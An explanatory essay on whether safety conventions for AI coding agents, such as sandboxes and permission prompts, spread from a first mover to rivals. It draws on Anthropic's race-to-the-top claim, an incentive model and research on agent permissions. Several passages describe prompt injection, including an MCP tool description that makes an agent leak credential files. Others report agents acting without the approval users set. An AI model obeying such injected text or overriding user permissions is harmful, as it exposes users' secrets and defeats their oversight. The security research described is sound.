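# Conditions under which a first mover's agent safety conventions spread across an industry

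## Agents, their safety conventions and the race-to-the-top claim

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or querying a database. A coding agent reads, writes and runs code, either on a developer's machine or in the cloud. A mistaken or manipulated command can delete work or leak passwords, so the companies that make agents add safeguards, such as asking the user before running a command. A safeguard becomes a safety convention when users and makers treat it as normal.

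Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has argued for years that one developer's safety practices can lead its rivals to adopt similar ones, an effect it calls a "race to the top". Coding agents are a fairly good test of this argument because several companies released similar products within about seven months of each other, and anyone who installs one can see which safeguards are on by default.

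### One session with a coding agent

Many coding agents run in the terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. The programmer Simon Willison calls them "terminal agents" and, in *Gemini CLI* (Willison, 2025), defines them as tools that can read and write files and execute commands on the user's behalf. These agents work in a loop in which the model responds to a request with a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step until it judges the task finished.

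Suppose a developer asks such an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads the test, changes a line of code and then needs to run the test suite. A permission prompt shows the developer the command, which runs only if she allows it. She does, and the command runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network the agent can reach. This sandbox lets the command write to the project folder but blocks network access.

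Suppose a package the tests load contains a script that tries to send the developer's access keys to a stranger's server. She approved a command to run tests and could not have foreseen this, but the sandbox still blocks the connection. The approval prompt lets a person judge what a command is for, and the sandbox limits the damage when that judgement is wrong. The sandbox also limits the damage from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

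A developer who faces dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The developer may also turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets some or all actions run without a prompt. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, called its early version "Yolo Mode". A sandbox can make auto-approval less risky. In an early guide to its Codex CLI, OpenAI offered "full auto-approval" with the agent confined to one directory and its network access turned off. Some products use a second model, instead of the user, to approve or block each action. In a company, an administrator can set any of these choices through a managed policy that employees cannot override.

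The agent may also need resources that are not on the developer's machine, such as the bug report that started the task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles such connections. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom integration, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Connecting ten applications to twenty data sources could require 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source implements it once, which takes only thirty implementations.

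MCP connects a host, the application that runs the model, to servers, which are programs that offer the model tools. Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that, in the first working version, the Claude Desktop app started servers as separate processes on the user's computer and exchanged messages with them. Each server presented a list of tools, resources and ready-made prompts that the model could use. Anthropic supplied finished servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

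A sandbox on the developer's laptop does not limit what a remote server does with a request once it arrives. Two MCP features bear on this problem. Tool annotations let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, and elicitation lets a server ask the user a question through the host. But the label comes from whoever wrote the server, so a host that relies on it is trusting that person.

### Who shipped what, and when

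The main products arrived in this order:

- November 24, 2024: Cursor released an early agent that could pick its own context and use the terminal, according to the changelog entry Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024).
- November 25, 2024: Anthropic released MCP as an open standard. The payments company Block and the software firm Apollo had already built it into their systems, and Anthropic named four makers of developer tools that were working with it.
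- February 6, 2025: GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previewed an agent mode for its Copilot assistant in test builds of the VS Code editor. Copilot could suggest terminal commands and, in the words of GitHub, "ask you to execute them".
- February 24, 2025: Anthropic opened Claude Code, its first coding agent, as a limited research preview. The announcement, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step".
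- April 16, 2025: OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source terminal agent, as Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, reported that day.
- May 16, 2025: OpenAI added a cloud agent, also named Codex, which worked in an isolated container without internet access. On the same day GitHub (2025) put Copilot's agent mode, with MCP support, into public preview for three more programming environments: JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode.
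- June 25, 2025: Google released Gemini CLI, also open source. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, listed built-in MCP support among its features, and that month's developer newsletter from Google (2025) advertised "Human in the Loop for oversight".

OpenAI had announced support for MCP in March 2025, so Anthropic's two largest rivals and Microsoft's GitHub had all adopted the protocol within about seven months of its release.

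Anthropic was first with MCP but not with a coding agent, so the dates don't fit a simple account in which it leads and the others follow. Eighteen days before Claude Code appeared, Copilot's preview was already asking users before it ran commands. A first mover is therefore the first company to ship a particular product or safeguard, and it can be a different company each time.

There was certainly some copying. On the day Codex CLI came out, Willison wrote in *openai/codex* that it looked like OpenAI's "version of Claude Code". A month later OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described working alongside such tools as "an industry norm". But that remark was about the tools, and a kind of product can become normal across an industry while its safeguards differ between makers.

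### The claim in Anthropic's words

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the race to the top in a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He called it the company's theory of change and said the aim was to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example".

Amodei's main example was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic assigned an early team to this research and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Job candidates told Amodei that the research had drawn them to Anthropic. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he said those companies soon had interpretability teams too. He thought some of them admired the work and others feared the comparison: "No one wants to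 look like the irresponsible actor." Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find something new that rivals were not yet doing, which Amodei counted as success.

The opposite of a race to the top is a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) summarised Amodei's version of it as companies competing to release products as quickly as possible without minding the risks.

Spelled out, the route from one firm's practice to its rivals' practice has six steps:

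1. The first mover adopts a practice that its rivals lack, and makes it public.
2. People whose opinion matters to the rivals notice, and can tell a company with the practice from one without it.
3. Those people act on the difference. They take a job, sign a contract or write a hostile article.
4. The rivals conclude that matching the practice costs less than going without it.
5. They copy its substance as well as its name.
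6. The first mover keeps the practice after its advantage has gone.

Amodei's story covers most of these steps but not the fifth. He reported that other companies had set up interpretability teams, but did not say whether they were any good. His example is also a favourable case for the race-to-the-top claim, because the people choosing between employers were researchers, who can judge research better than most customers can judge a sandbox. Interpretability teams also don't interrupt users, as permission prompts do by design.

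In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had often led and caused others to follow, but "not always", and that it had sometimes followed them. He also recalled that, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly to avoid setting off a race. He said the delay probably had real commercial costs. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so one company's restraint did not prevent the race it was worried about.

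### The precedent of the safety frameworks

The case Anthropic cites most directly is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published on September 19, 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The policy sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for the models of the time, ASL-3 for more dangerous ones, and higher levels left largely undefined. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

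In announcing the third version of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and that these would become voluntary standards or inform laws. It says the policy did encourage other companies, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, but the phrase is a little generous for Google DeepMind, whose Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024, eight months after the RSP. Anthropic adds that some companies have since deployed filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Governments followed too, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act all call for frontier developers to have some such framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis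 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, agrees that the company frameworks served as a foundation for this regulation.

Rivals did adopt something similar fairly soon, but it is harder to establish whether they did so because of Anthropic, since the order of publication is consistent with other explanations. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have arrived at similar documents in parallel, and that this makes the race-to-the-top claim harder to falsify than it looks. Amodei's own account lends some support to this caution. He told Fridman that Anthropic had worked out the if-then design with the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Paul Christiano, so rivals could have picked up the idea from them instead.

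On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its plans are now public goals against which Anthropic grades itself, rather than the hard commitments of earlier versions. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. It still promises to hold back a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the revised policy as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

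Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some safeguards required at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is the most important argument for a race to the top. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also cited "heightened competition".

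Sceptics saw Anthropic giving way to the pressure it had claimed to be redirecting. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was only the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. In his view, the companies share the blame for those incentives because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law but didn't. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and relays the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

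Anthropic and its critics both accept that a company finds it hard to keep a burdensome safety commitment when its competitors have made no equivalent one. They disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept this one anyway, and about who let the competition get so intense. Tegmark's objection also does not apply to the spread of the frameworks. Three leading laboratories published them, and legislators then wrote the practice into law.

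The episode seems to support only the narrower claim that rivals copy safety conventions they can adopt without giving up much. The parts of the RSP that spread were a published framework and, at some companies, filters against bioweapons requests. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and without an unreasonable burden. The pledge to pause would have been by far the most burdensome part, and even Anthropic, which invented it, dropped it. It did so before reaching the higher safety levels where it expected the real difficulty, so the pledge was never tested under those conditions.

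Safeguards on coding agents are relatively easy for companies to adopt. A sandbox takes engineering work and irritates some users, but a company can ship one without giving up its place at the frontier. If the burden on the adopter determines whether a convention spreads, permission prompts and sandboxes should spread more easily than a promise to stop training.

### Four levels of spread

The claim that rivals adopted a coding agent's safeguard can refer to any of four levels of adoption, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

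| Level | What is true of the safeguard | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A user who looks for it can switch it on | The maker's documentation |
| On by default | It runs in a fresh installation, before anyone changes a setting | A clean install, or documentation of the initial settings |
| In use | People keep it on during ordinary work | Usage data, surveys, administrators' records |
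| Works | It prevents the harm it is meant to prevent | Tests under realistic conditions, attacks included |

A safeguard can be on by default without being in use for every task. When OpenAI launched its cloud agent in May 2025, every task ran without internet access, and users could not lift the restriction. On June 3, OpenAI began letting users grant access, so nobody could tell from the launch setting how many tasks still ran offline.

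The levels also do not have to be reached in order. An administrator can impose a sandbox on a thousand employees through a managed policy even if the maker ships the product with the sandbox off, so the safeguard is in use without being the default. A permission prompt can be on by default and in use but still not work if the developer approves every request without reading it.

Most of the evidence that Anthropic and Amodei offer for the race to the top is at the level of availability. Other laboratories also have interpretability teams and safety frameworks. A safeguard is a convention in the full sense only if customers have come to expect it, in which case it should be on by default and most customers should leave it on. Availability is also the easiest level for a rival to reach, since adding an option to a settings menu is enough.

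## When a rival gains by copying a safety feature

A company that sees a new safeguard in a competitor's coding agent can leave it out of its own product, include it but keep it off by default, or turn it on by default. The simple model below shows why keeping it off by default can be the most profitable choice even when many buyers want the safeguard. The model is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers don't describe any real company.

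### The three options in numbers

The model has five quantities:

- M is the margin at stake, meaning the profit from all the buyers the rival could win or lose, before it pays for the feature.
- e is the share of that margin that comes from buyers who require the feature.
- q is the chance that those buyers can verify that a product has it.
- c is the cost of building it.
- f is the share of the other buyers, measured by margin, who leave because the feature gets in their way.

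Leaving the feature out is the baseline, with a gain of zero. If the rival builds the feature and ships it turned off by default, it wins the buyers who require the feature and can verify it. Those buyers switch it on themselves, and nobody else has to deal with it. The rival's gain is qeM − c.

If the rival ships the feature turned on by default, it wins the same buyers and pays the same building cost, but it also loses some of the other buyers because the feature adds friction. Its gain is qeM − c − f(1 − e)M.

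Suppose that M = 100, e = 0.3, q = 0.5, c = 2 and f = 0.2. Buyers who require the feature are worth 30, and half of that is 15, so shipping the feature switched off gains 15 − 2 = 13. The other buyers are worth 70, and a fifth of them leave if the feature is switched on, which costs 14, so shipping it on gains 13 − 14 = −1. The rival therefore adds the feature but leaves it switched off.

It is natural to hope that better information would fix this. But if only q changes, the gains are as follows:

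| Chance that buyers can verify (q) | Gain if shipped off | Gain if shipped on | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −16 | Omit |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | −8.5 | Ship off |
| 0.5 | 13 | −1 | Ship off |
| 0.75 | 20.5 | 6.5 | Ship off |
| 1 | 28 | 14 | Ship off |

Visibility (q) determines whether the rival builds the feature, and with these numbers a q of about 0.07 is enough. Visibility doesn't affect the default, because having the feature off by default is better for the rival than having it on by f(1 − e)M, or 14, whatever q and the building cost c are. Without a settings menu, the rival could only ship the feature turned on or leave it out, and it would ship it once q passed about 0.53.

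Shipping the feature on by default can still be the rival's best choice in two cases. The first is a penalty of more than 14 for shipping it turned off. The penalty must also cover omitting the feature, because otherwise the rival would gain 0 by removing it, compared with −1 by shipping it turned on. The second is a feature that reduces friction, making f negative. If f were −0.1, the feature would attract other buyers worth 7, and the rival would gain 20 by shipping it turned on, compared with 13 by shipping it turned off.

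All this assumes that the requiring buyers will accept a product with the feature off by default, as long as it is in the settings. Suppose instead that half of them refuse any product that ships with the feature off. With perfect verification, the rival would lose 15 by leaving it off, slightly more than the 14 it would save. With q at 0.5, the rival would lose only 7.5 and would still leave the feature off. So visibility can affect the default, but only if enough buyers care about the default itself. In the model, these buyers are one source of the penalty.

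### What buyers can see

The term q has the longest literature. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and potential buyers value it at one and a half times that, so both sides could gain from the sale of every car.

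But the buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, so it is worth 0.75 to a buyer who would have to pay 1. Buyers would also overpay on average at every other price, so nobody trades.

Coding agents still sell because buyers can judge for themselves whether an agent fixes their bugs. The problem applies to what buyers can't judge, such as whether the agent's sandbox leaks. If a secure sandbox and a leaky one look the same, they earn the same, and the leaky one is presumably cheaper to build. Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by the average of a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group rather than to the seller who supplied it. A first mover with an excellent sandbox may therefore improve the reputation of all coding agents, including its rivals'.

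In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used this theory to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. He and Tyler Moore later wrote that developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most users "cannot tell good security from bad" (reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the market's remedies for this. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can punish the brand by buying less in future. Anderson gives a reason for caution about relying on evaluators' certificates as a remedy for security. Under the Orange Book, an older evaluation scheme, the government tested products that it would rely on. Its European counterpart and then the Common Criteria, a later scheme, had vendors pay a commercial laboratory instead, which gave them a motive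 to shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. A certificate of that kind might make buyers more confident without helping them tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

Everett Rogers defined observability as the degree to which others can see the results of an innovation. According to his chapter *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, more observable innovations spread faster. He divides a technology into hardware, the physical tool, and software, the information that makes the tool useful, and argues that innovations consisting mostly of software are harder to observe and usually spread more slowly. A safeguard inside a coding agent is almost entirely software in this sense, which suggests that it would usually spread slowly.

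Observability is only one of the five attributes on Rogers's list. The others are relative advantage over existing options, compatibility with existing habits, complexity, and how easily people can try the innovation. Rogers notes that Tornatzky and Klein's review of 75 studies found the strongest support for advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for observability. This fits the arithmetic fairly well. If a visible feature makes people's work harder, showing it to more people won't fix its problem with relative advantage.

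### Friction now, protection later

Safeguards are what Rogers called preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid something bad later. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) says they spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. Examples in the book chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) include low-salt diets, flood insurance and burglar alarms.

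A sandbox is much like a burglar alarm. The alarm's owner pays for it and puts up with false alarms, and if no burglar ever comes, the owner can't tell whether it was worth having. Similarly, a developer notices every permission prompt and blocked download but may never find out which of them mattered. In the model, this delayed and uncertain reward would keep e small, because few buyers insist on the feature, while the immediate irritation would keep f above zero.

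Software makers have an extra reason to avoid friction when their success depends on other developers. Anderson observed that a software platform becomes more valuable as more people write programs for it, so its owner tries to make their work easy. He wrote that compulsory security "would subtract value" because it makes that work harder. In his example, Microsoft's Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful services switched on. By the four levels used for coding agents, these controls were available but mostly didn't work.

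The same reasoning probably applies to coding agents, whose users are developers and whose makers also want outside developers to build tools for them. However, f counts only the people who leave, and a user who can switch off an irritating safeguard in a few seconds has little reason to change products. An easy off switch therefore lets a rival copy the default and lose almost no users, but it also means the default protects fewer people. If a maker prevents users from switching the feature off, it protects more of them, but f is larger.

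A safety feature can also reduce friction for users. A sandbox that lets an agent run safely with fewer permission prompts could save them time, and a rival would then want it on by default for commercial reasons alone.

### What copying costs

A rival that comes second has an advantage in the building cost c. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, notes that making AI systems safe, secure and socially beneficial takes money for testing and research. It also takes time, which matters more if being first to market is worth a lot. But the paper also lists advantages of coming later. A late entrant can free-ride on the first company's research, and it knows more about the market and about what regulators will require.

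This kind of free-riding helps a race to the top. The first mover pays to establish that a safeguard is feasible and that customers tolerate it, and its rivals need only copy the result. With the other numbers unchanged, a rival would still offer the option unless c exceeded 15. However, a low c only helps the option spread and has no effect on whether rivals adopt the default.

Delay is the more serious obstacle. Anderson argued that where the leading product tends to take the whole market, it is rational to ship early and fix security in later versions. If coding agents are such a market, a delay of months could cost more than the engineers' salaries, and c would have to include that cost.

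### Where a penalty could come from

Askell and colleagues name three usual pressures on a company to make its products safe: market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or industry. They argue that all three may be too weak for AI. Buyers can't directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, for instance, and complex machine-learning models are no easier to evaluate. The paper is from 2019, before any of these coding agents existed, so its argument is about incentives in general.

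Anderson illustrates the effect of liability with disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The relevant difference was who paid for a failure. A maker of coding agents would face the kind of penalty in the model if it owed compensation when an unsandboxed agent leaked a customer's passwords, but not if it disclaimed all responsibility.

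Some harm also falls on people who never chose the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that users might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. An agent hijacked to reach other people's systems poses the same problem. Even a fully informed buyer has little reason to pay to prevent this harm, so it adds nothing to e.

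The reputational penalty is weaker than it looks because agent makers share it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry rather than on single firms. If a serious accident with one agent made business customers wary of all agents, the careless maker would bear only part of the loss.

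A law that covers only some countries can still change products sold elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules in this way the Brussels effect. One of her conditions for it is that splitting the product by market must be difficult or expensive. Otherwise, a company can follow the strict rule where it applies and ignore it elsewhere. Suppose half of the margin in the example comes from countries that penalise leaving the feature off. The rival would lose 7 to friction in those countries and another 7 if it kept the same default everywhere else, so it would keep one worldwide default only if maintaining two cost more than 7. Two versions may well be that expensive for a factory, but for a software company a default is one line in a configuration file. Strict rules in one place therefore seem unlikely to spread a default to the rest of the world by this route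 alone.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The chemical industry is a test case for what companies do when they adopt a safety programme and nobody punishes them for neglecting it. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, mainly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

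Every CMA member had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and over 100 management practices. The practices specified what a company should organise but set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no third party had to check it. One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

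King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. From these comparisons they gave each firm a score for relative emissions, and they used the yearly change in that score to judge whether the firm was improving.

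The firms that joined in 1990 polluted more for their size and sector than those that stayed out. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to gain from improving the industry's image.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at about 0.045 points a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for annual changes. It was statistically significant in the simpler regression. In a second regression, which removes stable differences between firms, the gap was in the same direction but not significant. That estimate relies on the few firms that joined late or left early, so it is based on little data. King and Lenox therefore warn against claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

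Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members. One interpretation in the study is that Responsible Care helped more outside its membership than within it, perhaps because critics turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, a safety programme can put pressure on rivals even when its own members do little, which supports the race to the top in an unexpected way.

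The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Their regressions explain only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The data also leave out worker accidents and other matters the programme covered, and members might have done better on those.

One explanation is that outsiders could see that a firm belonged to Responsible Care but could not easily see how it behaved, so a poor performer could join for the reputation and skip the work. In the model's terms, membership was the cheap version of the feature, and nothing rewarded firms for adopting the expensive one. A company that advertises a sandbox but ships it turned off is in a similar position.

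King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, where the political scientist Joseph Rees judged self-regulation highly successful. The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice revealed its assessments to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of sanctions was not the only difference, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, such as regulators, independent certifiers, campaigners or the press.

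Responsible Care later moved in this direction. According to a defence of the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King now names outside pressure and impartial checks as marks of effective programmes.

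The parallel with coding agents is imperfect. Responsible Care was a formal programme run by a trade association, whereas the race to the top depends on companies imitating each other one at a time. An unsafe agent can harm the customer who pays for it, which gives its maker a stronger commercial reason to care than a factory whose pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A default setting is much easier to inspect than a chemical plant, but it is harder to find out whether people keep the safeguard on and whether it works. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made factories report.

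### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model is static, but every term in it can change. If a safeguard catches on, more buyers require it and e rises. At e = 0.9, the other buyers are worth only 10, the friction loss shrinks from 14 to 2, and a mild penalty is enough to change the default. Rogers describes a similar threshold, where very few people adopt an innovation until about 20 to 30% of a community knows of it and adoption then becomes much faster, though he says the exact point differs for every innovation. So a safeguard that rivals ship switched off today could still become a default later.

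The model also has only one rival. Buyers who dislike a safeguard can leave only if another product lacks it. If every maker turned it on in the same month, most of those buyers would have nowhere to go, and f would fall towards zero. Each maker would then be tempted to switch it off again to attract the others' dissatisfied customers. Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem of this kind. Two of the factors they think help companies cooperate correspond to terms in the model. Limited exposure means that a company loses little if it acts responsibly and the others don't, and limited advantage means that it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate. They add mutual trust, large shared gains from cooperation and large shared losses from its failure, none of which a model with a single rival can represent.

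Like much of the literature on corporate responsibility, the model assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume this for most of their paper but call it a worst case, because the people who run and staff AI companies have other motives, which mostly favour safety. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Goodwill may be enough to outweigh a gap of 2 in a market of 100 but not a gap of 14.

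The model treats the buyer and the user as one person. In a large organisation, a security department may choose the agent while the developers deal with the prompts. A buyer who doesn't have to answer the prompts may demand more protection than the users would choose, or may buy from a famous supplier to avoid blame, as Anderson describes managers doing. Rogers reports that American towns adopted fluoridated water faster when a mayor or city manager decided than when the public voted. An administrator who sets a managed policy decides for the developers, as a mayor does for a town, so the default matters most to individual developers and small teams with no administrator. In the model, these are mostly the buyers who never asked for the feature.

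## Whether buyers can tell how safe an agent is

The model of a rival's choice used a single number, q, for the chance that buyers can verify a safety feature. With a real coding agent, that chance depends on what they want to verify. Anyone who installs the agent can see a permission prompt, a settings page or a label saying that commands run in a sandbox. Whether an attack succeeds depends on less visible things, such as which files and connections the sandbox blocks, how often an automatic reviewer approves a harmful action, and what the agent does before it asks for consent.

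In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) built an MCP tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description, which goes to the model, contained an instruction to read two files of credentials and pass their contents along in an extra field called "sidenote". The researchers then made a harmless request, such as adding 12 and 12. Cursor let the tool read the files once the user approved, and gave no warning of the risk. A buyer who checked only that Cursor asks for approval would have missed this weakness.

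### Five agents seen from outside

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried to find out how much an outsider can learn about an agent's permissions. In late May and early June 2026 they examined five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and Codex as a desktop agent.

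The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment and gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, except for ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permissions to grant. They asked each agent to do a task, repeated it under every available setting, and then withdrew the access to see whether that worked. This let them inspect the menus, the agents' behaviour and, for Claude, a log of its tool calls. All five products were closed-source, so the researchers couldn't inspect the rules by which an agent decided whether to ask.

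The agents tended towards two extremes. Four relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. When the agents didn't ask, they mostly used methods that users could hardly see or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex's automatic reviewer was easier to see because it has its own setting, which is off by default, but a user who turns it on has to accept it for every tool in the session.

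The Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The only way they found to stop it was to remove Claude's access to the tool. Similarly, an old session in Claude Cowork kept its permission to delete files even though the on-screen warning implied otherwise.

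A careful buyer would check the label on a setting, and here the label was wrong. Establishing that took repeated tests and reading the browser's log. However, an unwanted draft does little harm, and the product was a chatbot rather than a coding agent. Products like these also change quickly, so the behaviour may not last.

The research literature didn't offer buyers a finished alternative either. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed between 2024 and 2026. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, eleven expressed their rules in a formally precise way, and twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement worked correctly. The commercial agents rarely emphasised any of these aims, but most let users change a permission later, which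 only six of the proposals clearly allowed.

Open-source agents are easier to inspect. A security team can read the code of Codex CLI or Gemini CLI and see how the agent requests permission or starts a sandbox. The team still has to run tests to learn how often a model acting as reviewer makes a mistake.

### What makers publish

Buyers who can't test an agent themselves have to rely on what its maker discloses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of December 31, 2025. It draws on public documents and correspondence with developers, and involved no experimental testing. The Index covers Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI but leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

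Four of the 30 agents had their own system card, which is a maker's report on the risks and abilities of the agent itself and not only the model inside it. They were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the same paper counts only two, but the main findings name all four.) The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. There was no information on third-party testing for 23 agents, and the Index documents such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information.

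In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the underlying language model. A report on the model leaves out much of what matters for a coding agent, such as whether it runs inside a tight sandbox or with full access to a developer's laptop.

Coding agents do better in the Index than most other agents. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight safety fields, and the nine agents with a documented sandbox or virtual machine were mainly developer tools and browser agents. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly in this market, had both published system cards for their coding agents. This is consistent with a race to the top in disclosure, although the Index doesn't establish who influenced whom.

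Good disclosure doesn't guarantee good protection, though. Staufer and colleagues also list Claude Code among eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. A buyer could take this as a warning about the product, or as a sign that more people have looked for its flaws.

### Rankings and tests

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which scores 100 agents, is the closest thing to an industry ranking. It places coding agents second of ten classes for capability but eighth for defence, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The report also found that 83% of the defences that makers claim lack independent verification. The defences that limit damage most, such as isolating the agent's commands, were the hardest to verify.

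AIRQ scores agents without attacking them. According to *AIRQ Introduction* by Adversa AI, the security company that leads the project, each score comes from public evidence about the agent's documented default configuration. The company limits the credit for unproven claims. A defence that only the vendor has documented can earn at most two points out of three, and an approval system that users can bypass in a single step can earn only one. Optional safeguards don't raise the score, so the method rewards better defaults.

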